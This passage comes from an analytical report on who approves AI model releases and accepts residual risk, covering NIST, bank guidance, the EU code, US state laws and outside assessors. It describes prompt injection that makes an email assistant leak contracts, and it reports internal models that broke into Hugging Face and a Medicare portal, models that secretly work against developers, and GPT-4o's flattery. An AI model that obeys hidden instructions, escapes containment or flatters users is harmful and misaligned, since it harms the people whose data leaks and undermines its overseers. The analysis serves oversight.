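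It would also help to know how much the cancellation cost OpenAI. If GPT-6.2 was already due in November, dropping GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost the company only a few weeks of sales. That would still be a reasonable response to a bad test result. But the case would be much better evidence that a review can withstand commercial pressure if OpenAI retrained the model after finding the cause, because the review would then have changed what customers received.

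### Doubts about the strongest internal models

Existing rules address the decision to release a model much better than the decision to keep using it inside the company. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

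Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's last point matters because a company's staff may give a model access to code, computing power and the internet even when the company withholds it from release to protect the public from criminal misuse. The Medicare breach, for example, involved an internal model. If reviewers reject a release but the company still uses the model internally, their decision may move the risk to where fewer outsiders can see it.

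The article is good evidence that serious disagreement exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is. It wasn't a survey, and employees with strong doubts have more reason to talk to a reporter than colleagues who think the tests are going well. Still, the employees closest to these models may know about problems that no published test covers. Their doubts are more useful before a decision than after, and the GPT-4o review shows what can happen when a company sets such doubts aside because the numbers look good.

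### Why these cases are a biased sample

People outside a company hear about a release review only if something makes it visible. Musk's lawsuit produced the testimony about the safety board, and journalists uncovered the Indian test and the cancelled launch. GPT-4o's users could see its flattery, and OpenAI chose to publish its account of the August pause. In an ordinary review, a security engineer might object to a feature and the product team might fix it, delaying the launch by two weeks, without anyone outside the company finding out.

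This can make reviews look worse than they are. Suppose reviewers object to 100 releases, and executives overrule half of the objections and accept the other half. If outsiders learn of 40% of the overruled objections, because some end in visible harm or a lawsuit, and only 10% of the accepted ones, they will hear about 20 overrulings and five acceptances. They would conclude that executives overrule reviewers 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. (All these numbers are invented.)

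The bias can also go the other way. Companies like to announce that they have put safety first, so a voluntary pause is more likely to become public than a quiet decision to launch over an objection. Some overruled objections never become public because nothing went wrong, or because nobody connected the harm with the release. More than three years passed before Microsoft's test in India became public with the company's confirmation. Six cases aren't enough to tell which bias is larger.

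OpenAI appears in all six cases, but this is weak evidence that it handles reviews worse than its competitors do. More is known about OpenAI because former directors and executives testified at a trial it faced, and because it has published a good deal about its own mistakes. A developer that kept its disputes private and settled its lawsuits would barely appear in a list like this one. The cases also involve famous models, which the press follows. A dispute over whether an email assistant may write to outside addresses would get almost no attention unless a contract leaked.

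Companies could correct much of this by publishing a few totals each year: how many releases they reviewed, how many drew a formal objection, how often executives overruled one, and how many launches they delayed or cancelled because of one. These totals would not reveal dangerous details. Companies would need to use the same definition of a formal objection, since otherwise a company could improve its record by persuading reviewers to raise concerns informally.

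## Who holds the risk that remains after release?

The person who accepts a risk, the team that manages it, the company that is liable for it and the people it harms are often all different. For the email assistant, the executive in charge of the product signs the risk acceptance. Product engineers and security operations staff then keep the safeguards working and watch for attacks. If a contract leaks, the company may have to pay compensation. The leak could harm the other party to the contract, who may never have heard of the assistant.

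The executive's signature makes one person answerable for the decision. It doesn't settle who pays, and it doesn't protect the other party.

### Who could sign for 50 leaks a month

Suppose 10,000 hostile messages reach the assistant's users each month (all figures in this example are invented). If 4% succeed, 400 contracts leak. The filter cuts the success rate to 0.5%, which reduces the leaks to 50. At this volume at least one leak is practically certain either way, so the executive needs to know how many to expect. An executive may sign more readily when told that 99.5% of attacks fail than when told that 50 contracts will leak every month, though both describe the same risk.

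The product manager shouldn't sign for the remaining risk, because they own the finding and are under pressure to launch. The head of the platform team can vouch for the filter but has no authority over the product. The company could let the executive in charge of a product accept up to 50 expected leaks a month, require the chief operating officer's signature for up to 200, and require the chief executive to consult the board before accepting more. Under these limits, the product's executive could sign for the assistant with the filter, but only the chief executive could approve it without the filter.

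A limit of 50 leaks a month gives people a reason to produce an estimate that meets it. In the earlier example, the platform team estimated a leak rate of 0.5% from its own tests, but the red team estimated 1.2% using new attacks. That would mean 120 leaks a month, more than the product's executive could accept. The limit should therefore apply to the red team's estimate. It should also depend on severity, since 50 leaked merger agreements are much worse than 50 leaked catering orders.

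### What a risk acceptance record should contain

Suppose that the team improves the filter and the red team tests it again. The record might look like this.

| Part of the record | For the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Scope | Outgoing mail, on one named model version, for up to 10,000 hostile messages a month |
| Evidence | Red team's result: 20 leaks in 4,000 new attacks, or 0.5% |
| Expected harm | About 50 leaked contracts a month, affecting employees and the other parties to the contracts |
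| Safeguards relied on | The filter, alerts on unusual outgoing mail and a tested off switch |
| Authorised signatory | The executive in charge of the product, by name |
| Expiry date | 90 days after signing; outgoing mail then switches off unless the executive renews the acceptance |
| Events that reopen it | A new model version, new permissions, an attack that reliably beats the filter, more than 46 detected leaks in a month, or a new executive |

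Twenty leaks in 4,000 attacks is consistent with a true rate of about 0.31% to 0.77%, or 31 to 77 leaks a month. A cautious company would compare the top of that range with its limit and send the decision to the chief operating officer. The top of the range also explains the figure of 46, because monitoring that catches only 60% of leaks would detect about 46 out of 77.

The expiry date matters most when nothing has gone wrong. Without it, a risk acceptance that made sense for a small trial could still be in force two years later, when the assistant has ten times as many users. Switching the feature off by default when the acceptance expires forces someone to look at the evidence again.

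### The US government's authorising official

US federal agencies already have a detailed version of this process in the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A senior "authorizing official" formally takes responsibility for operating a system, and only this official can accept its risk. A representative can do almost all the preparation but can't make or sign the decision.

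The authorising official usually controls the system's budget or runs the operation that depends on it. They can't also be the system's owner, a role NIST compares to a program manager's. At the company with the email assistant, the product manager would be the system owner and the executive the authorising official.

The official receives a summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a list of planned repairs with dates. They also consult a "risk executive", a person or group that looks at risk across the organisation. The decision states its conditions, its end date and the events that could trigger a review. The official can bring the end date forward, restrict who uses the system or withdraw approval if staff break the conditions. If the official refuses approval for a system that is already running, all activity stops. A new official must review the risk and sign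 in their own name, so nobody can say that a predecessor approved it.

One weakness is that the official decides how independent the assessors must be. The official must follow any applicable law and policy and consult others, including the inspector general's office, but an executive keen to launch could still prefer lenient testers. A company could give this choice to internal audit instead.

The process fits AI products less well. Assessors check whether safeguards work as intended, and the email filter could do so while 50 contracts leak every month. The list of planned repairs is also less useful for a weakness that has no known repair. The executive might keep renewing the acceptance every 90 days, so a company could require a more senior signature after the third renewal. An AI supplier can also change a model without the customer doing anything. NIST includes software upgrades and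 supply chain changes among the events that can trigger a review, but the customer has to find out about the change first.

NIST wrote the framework for federal agencies and only encourages companies to use it. The framework is still in use, and in June 2026 NIST finalised companion guidance that follows the same steps.

### Banks' rules for model risk

Banks have long used models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold in reserve. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of these models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

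The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It would cover a bank's credit-scoring model but not its email assistant. The bank would have to rely on its general risk management for the assistant. The regulators planned to request information about these newer kinds of AI, according to the consultancy KPMG.

Even so, several of the guidance's ideas would help with the email assistant. One is "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get changes made. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on what they find. A company's red team may well have the expertise and independence but lack the standing.

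Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but under the Federal Reserve's guidance, an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. The Federal Reserve then recommends that banks tell the people affected by the decision about the model's limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For the email assistant, this could mean a month's trial with 50 employees whose mailboxes contain no customer contracts.

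Banks also compare a model's predictions with what happens, and the company could compare the 50 leaks it expected with the number it detected. But past results are a less reliable guide for an assistant under attack than for a credit model, because attackers change their methods when one stops working.

Under the bank guidance, banks should define who is responsible for each activity, but they need not reserve risk acceptance for one person, as NIST does with its authorising official. The guidance also defines model risk by its financial consequences, whereas NIST's official must consider harm to individuals and other organisations as well. A company that copied only the bank guidance might therefore give too little weight to a leak that embarrassed someone outside the company but caused no financial loss.

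### How small acceptances add up

The company with the email assistant might have three other AI products with the same weakness. Suppose the executives in charge of them accept 40 leaked documents a month from the calendar assistant, 30 from document search and 45 from the customer service agent. Each executive has stayed within the limit of 50. But together with the email assistant, the products leak 165 documents a month. Only the chief operating officer could have approved that many, and nobody has seen the total.

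NIST warns that authorising officials may have a narrow view and not fully understand the risk to the whole organisation. The Federal Reserve recommends assessing models in aggregate as well as individually, including their reliance on common data, assumptions or methods. If all four products use the same filter, an attacker who learns to bypass it can get into all of them. The email assistant's leak rate would then rise from 0.5% to 4%. If the other products' rates also rose eightfold, the total would reach 1,320 leaks a month.

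Separate decisions about a single product can also create a larger risk together. Suppose the platform team accepts that the filter skips very large attachments because scanning them is slow. The product team accepts that the assistant reads attachments without asking. Security operations accepts that minor alerts wait from Friday evening until Monday. Each decision is defensible, but together they let an attacker hide instructions in a large attachment on Friday night and have the weekend to collect contracts.

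A shared register of risk acceptances would help if each entry listed the safeguards it relies on. The platform team could then look up every acceptance that depends on the filter, and tell the people who signed them, before letting the filter skip large attachments. Someone with a view of the whole company also needs to set a limit on the total risk accepted. Otherwise, a team could split one large risk into several small ones, none of which would reach the chief operating officer.

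### How risk moves between companies

The company rents its model, so its contract with the supplier affects who pays for a leak. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must judge whether the model's outputs suit their purpose and when a person should review them. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise that it is error-free. It will defend customers against claims that their authorised, paid use infringes someone's intellectual property, but it makes no similar promise about stolen data. Except for obligations to defend against such claims, each side's liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits or data.

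OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users of its agents responsible for the actions those agents take on their behalf. Users must also set appropriate limits and review what the agents do. Holding the user responsible is reasonable when they tell an agent to buy the wrong flight. It is harder when an attacker's invisible instructions make the agent forward a contract, because the user could fairly argue that the agent wasn't acting on their behalf.

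In the May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers, OpenAI promised to follow its stated security measures and to provide independent audit reports on request, up to once a year. It did not guarantee that it would correct defects. A customer had to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party made a claim over an application the customer had built. The agreement had a 12-month limit on liability, with exceptions such as gross negligence.

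Cloud platforms add another company to the chain. Microsoft divides AI systems into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it and the way people use that application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. A Microsoft e-book explains that a customer who builds an application on Azure AI has to secure it. If the customer buys a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft takes on more of the work, but the customer still controls who has access and what data the assistant can reach. Microsoft, which sells these finished products, recommends starting with them because they leave the customer with the least to do.

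| Party | What it takes on | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as model supplier | Defence against intellectual property claims | Deciding whether outputs are suitable and need human review |
| OpenAI, as model supplier | Stated security measures and audit reports | Claims about customers' own applications |
| Microsoft, as cloud platform | Security of the layers it runs | User access, data and any application the customer builds |
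| Business that deploys the assistant | Permissions, monitoring, testing and whatever it promises its own users | The model's built-in tendency to follow hidden instructions |

The last row shows the main gap. The deploying business can't retrain the supplier's model, inspect its training data or make the supplier fix a weakness by a certain date. It can remove the model's ability to send mail, screen messages, test each new version or change suppliers. The liability limits in OpenAI's agreement and Anthropic's terms also leave most of the cost with the customer. For example, if each leak costs the company $2,000, 50 leaks a month would cost $1.2 million a year. If the company pays its supplier $200,000 a year, it could recover at most that amount under such a limit, a sixth of its losses, and only if the supplier was liable.

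Suppliers have a reasonable case for these limits. They can't see what each customer connects to the model, and a customer who paid $200 could otherwise claim millions for a leak that its own careless permissions made possible. But a supplier that pays for little of the damage from prompt injection has less reason to reduce it. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from a security company, says AI vendors almost universally answered the company's reports of flaws with "It's not our problem." The company has an interest in finding flaws, but its complaint fits the way several suppliers limit what they accept from researchers.

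Microsoft's division of responsibility leaves some overlap too. Both the platform and the application are supposed to have a safety system against malicious input, so each company could leave it to the other to screen incoming mail. The contract or the customer's risk acceptance record should name the company that screens each kind of content.

Federal agencies have a useful procedure for services they don't run themselves. When an agency uses a system that another agency has approved, it reviews the provider's evidence and can ask for more safeguards, or add its own if the provider refuses. Even with the provider's approval, the agency's own official must still sign an "authorization to use", which accepts the risk to the agency's information.

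A company that rents a model should do the same, although it will probably get less evidence. An audit of the supplier's security controls is useful, but it won't show how often the model forwards a contract when a stranger asks it to by email. The company must measure that in its own product.

### Security chief or business executive

The argument for having the security chief sign is that they understand the attack and gain little from the launch. But a security chief gets the blame for a leak and no credit for a popular product, so they may refuse risks that are worth taking. They usually can't pay for a repair or withdraw the feature either. The security leaders in the IANS survey already felt responsible for decisions they hadn't made, and asking them to sign would make that responsibility official.

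The executive can change the product but has the opposite bias. NIST still has an official in the executive's position decide whether to accept the risk. It lets the security chief assess the system or act as that official's representative, but neither role includes making that decision.

NIST's approach seems right if the security chief controls the evidence. The security chief could sign a separate statement that about 50 leaks a month is a fair estimate, and could take a disagreement to the chief operating officer. The executive could then decide that the assistant is worth 50 leaks a month, but couldn't lower the estimate to 20. The company could also charge the cost of leaks to the product's budget, so the executive has a financial reason to care about them.

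### Accepting risk for other people

A machine learning team can accept a model that writes slightly duller summaries, but it is badly placed to accept the risk of leaks on behalf of users. It may not know which mailboxes the model will read, and it doesn't control the product's budget or permissions. The team can report what the model does and recommend against using it.

Even the executive can't consent for the people who might be harmed. Suppose the assistant earns the company $300,000 a month before leaks, and each leak costs the company $2,000 and other people $8,000. Fifty leaks in a month would cost the company $100,000, leaving it $200,000 ahead, but would cost other people $400,000. The assistant's value to its users might make up the $200,000 difference, but the other party to a leaked contract gets none of that value.

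Asking everyone for consent isn't practical. People already email contracts without asking everyone mentioned in them, even though email also leaks. A better standard is to require whoever signs off on the risk to count harm to outsiders as well as to the company. The company can also tell employees about the risk, let them turn the assistant off for sensitive mail, and promptly warn anyone whose contract has leaked.

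### Absolute and marginal risk

NIST's test is absolute, because the official must decide whether the risk of operating a system is acceptable. A marginal test measures how much a decision adds to the risk people already face. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow limited use of a marginal test in their release rules when a competitor's model already poses a similar danger.

The marginal test suits updates, because rejecting the filter over the 50 leaks a month that remain would leave people with 400. But its result depends on the comparison, since the filtered assistant leaks 350 fewer contracts a month than the unfiltered one and 50 more than an assistant that can't send outgoing mail. An executive who wants to launch will prefer the first comparison, so the record should include both.

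A marginal test can also let risk grow without limit. Suppose the company approves any update that raises the number of leaks by no more than 10%. Ten updates that each add 10% would raise 50 leaks a month to about 130, and all ten would pass. A fixed ceiling of 50 would have stopped the first one. The company can compare versions by marginal risk, but it needs an absolute limit to decide whether the assistant should send outside mail at all.

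## What do laws, standards and outside assessors demand?

Laws and standards mostly require companies to write down who is responsible for an AI model's risks, but rarely require that person to have the power to stop a release. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because signatories promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. However, each company decides which risks are acceptable. Outside assessors can criticise a decision but can't block it.

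Most of these rules concern severe harm from the most powerful models. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If each contract the email assistant leaks costs everyone involved a total of $10,000, as in the earlier example, it would take 100,000 leaks to reach $1 billion, or about 167 years at 50 leaks a month. The company may still have duties under data protection law. In the EU, it generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak of personal data.

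| Instrument | Who must be responsible | Does it bind? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Different people for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risk | No, but it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which does | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, which must publish its governance practices | Yes | In force since January |
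| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, under similar rules | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | An internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No | First deadline is 31 December |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Executive leadership | No | In use since 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management and the managers it designates | Only if a company seeks certification or a contract requires it | In use since 2023 |

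### Four roles in the EU code

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Signatories promise to define four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages risk.
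- **Ownership:** executives who run research or products manage the risks those activities create, and the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the overseers whether all this is adequate.

This is close to the three lines model that banks use. Companies have some freedom in assigning the roles, but under the code's recommended arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Jared Kaplan, who led Anthropic's scientific work and oversaw its scaling policy, could own the risks under this arrangement, but a different executive would have to monitor them.

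OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives oversight to the directors of OpenAI's Irish company and names nobody for the other three roles. The document is a public summary, so the full version may include more detail. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to write a plan for correcting any failure to follow the code. Its legal staff oversee changes to the framework. Material changes go to the Irish directors and the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days.

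The code also allows signatories to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, but they don't have to wait for approval. They must have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

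A developer that hasn't signed the code must still comply with the AI Act and show the Commission how it does so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Commission officials are therefore the only people outside the companies with a clear power under these instruments to take a model off the market. If they use it, they will usually do so after a release. The power would also do little about a model that a company never intended to sell, like the OpenAI model that entered the Medicare portal.

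### California and New York

SB 53 applies most strictly to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must explain how they review the evidence when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and which governance practices make sure staff follow the framework. The law doesn't specify who should make the decision, so a developer can comply by leaving it to the chief executive.

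The law can still give a company's promises some force. If a developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The possible penalty would make it harder for two executives to informally waive a rule that every model must pass a safety review.

However, the two developers with the most detailed approval rules have put much of that detail outside the documents they use to comply with the law. OpenAI's official framework under California's law is its Frontier Governance Framework, but its release procedure is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary, and the company deals with legal requirements in separate documents. So it is unclear whether OpenAI's chief executive would break the law by ignoring the Safety Advisory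 Group, or Anthropic's by overriding the Responsible Scaling Officer. California also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a company that publishes one procedure and follows another.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours. These deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the law's definition, and the Hugging Face break-in did not meet California's definition.

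California also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over them. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. These rules may do more than the published framework to help someone stop a bad release, because directors can overrule a chief executive if they hear about the problem. But a quarterly briefing could easily come after the launch. The RAISE Act has no similar section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

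### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

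The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the meeting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The deadlines come from a White House statement, which Stan (2026) summarises in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

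By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

The auditors could start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. They might help write better standards, but they would then be less independent when auditing against them. The companies have also not agreed a date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow audit and naming an existing group as its safety team.

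None of the dated commitments covers who can stop a release. The board committee comes closest, but its stated job is to review compliance, and it may see the evidence only after a launch. The accord may still help at companies where directors hear about safety mainly from the chief executive. Developers that didn't sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have made none of these commitments.

### NIST and ISO standards

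Two voluntary standards also apply to ordinary companies, including the one with the email assistant. One is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is separate from NIST's rules for federal systems. Organisations that follow it should document who does what, and their executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Someone should decide whether a system's development or deployment should proceed, and staff should know who can switch off a system that isn't behaving as intended.

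ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires top management to assign responsibilities. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept any risk that remains. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows the standard.

For the email assistant, either standard would prompt the company to name the executive who accepts the leaks and the person who can turn off outgoing mail. But the company could accept 400 leaks a month and still be certified, because ISO 42001 sets no maximum. A customer should therefore ask for the attack results as well as the certificate.

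### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside assessment could reveal whether these arrangements work. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations that test or study AI models. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the excerpts from OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

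| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by studying what happens inside the model | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
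| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, no payment, and public results only on released models |

METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring before the pilots began. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can use resources such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different stages of training.

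Transluce has published the most detail about disputes. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, the company it is assessing. It can then take the disagreement to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly if that doesn't settle it. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Sharing these findings is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee can halt a release and an assessor can't.

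The public will see less, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may say whether the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were all in internal testing, so this restriction could hide the results that outsiders most need. OpenAI has reasons to protect its unreleased models, but it could let Transluce publish a general warning without describing how a model works.

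Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, also bar it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a team switched off a monitor to finish a test on time. The engineer may be wrong, so it's sensible to check. But asking OpenAI to confirm the story could reveal who told it, and other engineers may then say less. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

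NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics consider the pilots much weaker than Altman's promise. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, called the promise an "awkward overpromise".

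OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise as Altman made it. The lack of Slack access matters because many of the failures described earlier were failures of communication. For example, Slack messages might show an assessor why on-call staff let the suspicious evaluation continue in June, which a saved copy of the model wouldn't. But Slack also contains customers' secrets and employees' private conversations. Access to the channels where staff discuss incidents would give assessors most of the benefit with much less intrusion.

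*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security vulnerabilities and reasonable while an attack still works. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding that executives ignored a failed test, because it wouldn't help an attacker.

### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

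Anthropic has its own system of outside review, based on the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Under its policy, a full review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that readers need to assess the risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could automate the company's research or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times.

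The trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a version with only legally necessary redactions and have 30 days to comment publicly. About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a check of whether it followed its own procedures.

The timing limits what a review can achieve. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report before the board and the trust receive it. The outside reviewers may get it up to a week after that, so their comments can arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may later require this. Finishing them before the chief executive decides would help more.

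METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed two of these reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. An outside reviewer can therefore improve the written argument, but in this case the models were already in use.

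In an August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the first review of that report, relied only on the report's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it when they write.

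METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also found that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version said the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

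The difference matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling of the rate of progress as part of the test for its strictest category. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.1 (an invented figure), there is about a 38% chance that the true value is above two. Anthropic did think its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a manager who read only "not yet" could think the company was comfortably below the threshold.

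METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published at the same time, shows the limits of greater access. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say how much was redacted, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern when the subject is how to do AI research faster, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment.

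Anthropic has also used its Risk Reports to disclose problems that no outside reviewer is known to have raised first. In the August report, it said that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons had not run on contractor chats for about 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's policy requires it to report notable departures from the safeguards it has described. The gap had already ended in April, but the board, the public and other developers could still learn from the disclosure.

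### Can anyone stop a release?

There is a strong case that these rules mainly produce documents. No US rule described here requires a company to give anyone a veto, and the EU code lets the developer decide what risk is acceptable. The reviews happen at fixed intervals or after a decision, while models may come out every few months.

The penalties may also be too small to change a decision. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover would earn an extra $500 million by launching a month early. California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that gain. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, but on money alone it would deter the company only if the chance of paying it in full were above one in three. (The turnover and the gain are invented, and the calculation ignores damage to the company's reputation.)

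The argument that the rules give people power depends on how companies use the documents. If a report needs a risk officer's signature, the officer can refuse to sign. A director who has read an unredacted assessment can't later claim ignorance, and may demand a delay to avoid blame. A whistleblower can compare what the company did with what it published. The code's separate monitoring executive is especially useful because that person doesn't run the research or products under review. If that executive writes that the risk is unacceptable and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the written warning is evidence for the Commission.

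These powers are real but indirect, and they work best when the people involved are willing to risk their jobs. So far, the rules have done more to create records than to give anyone a veto. Without deciding which models are safe, lawmakers could require each developer to give someone outside research and product development a temporary veto, like the two-week hold suggested earlier. They could also protect that person from dismissal for using the veto, and require the company to report each hold to the regulator.
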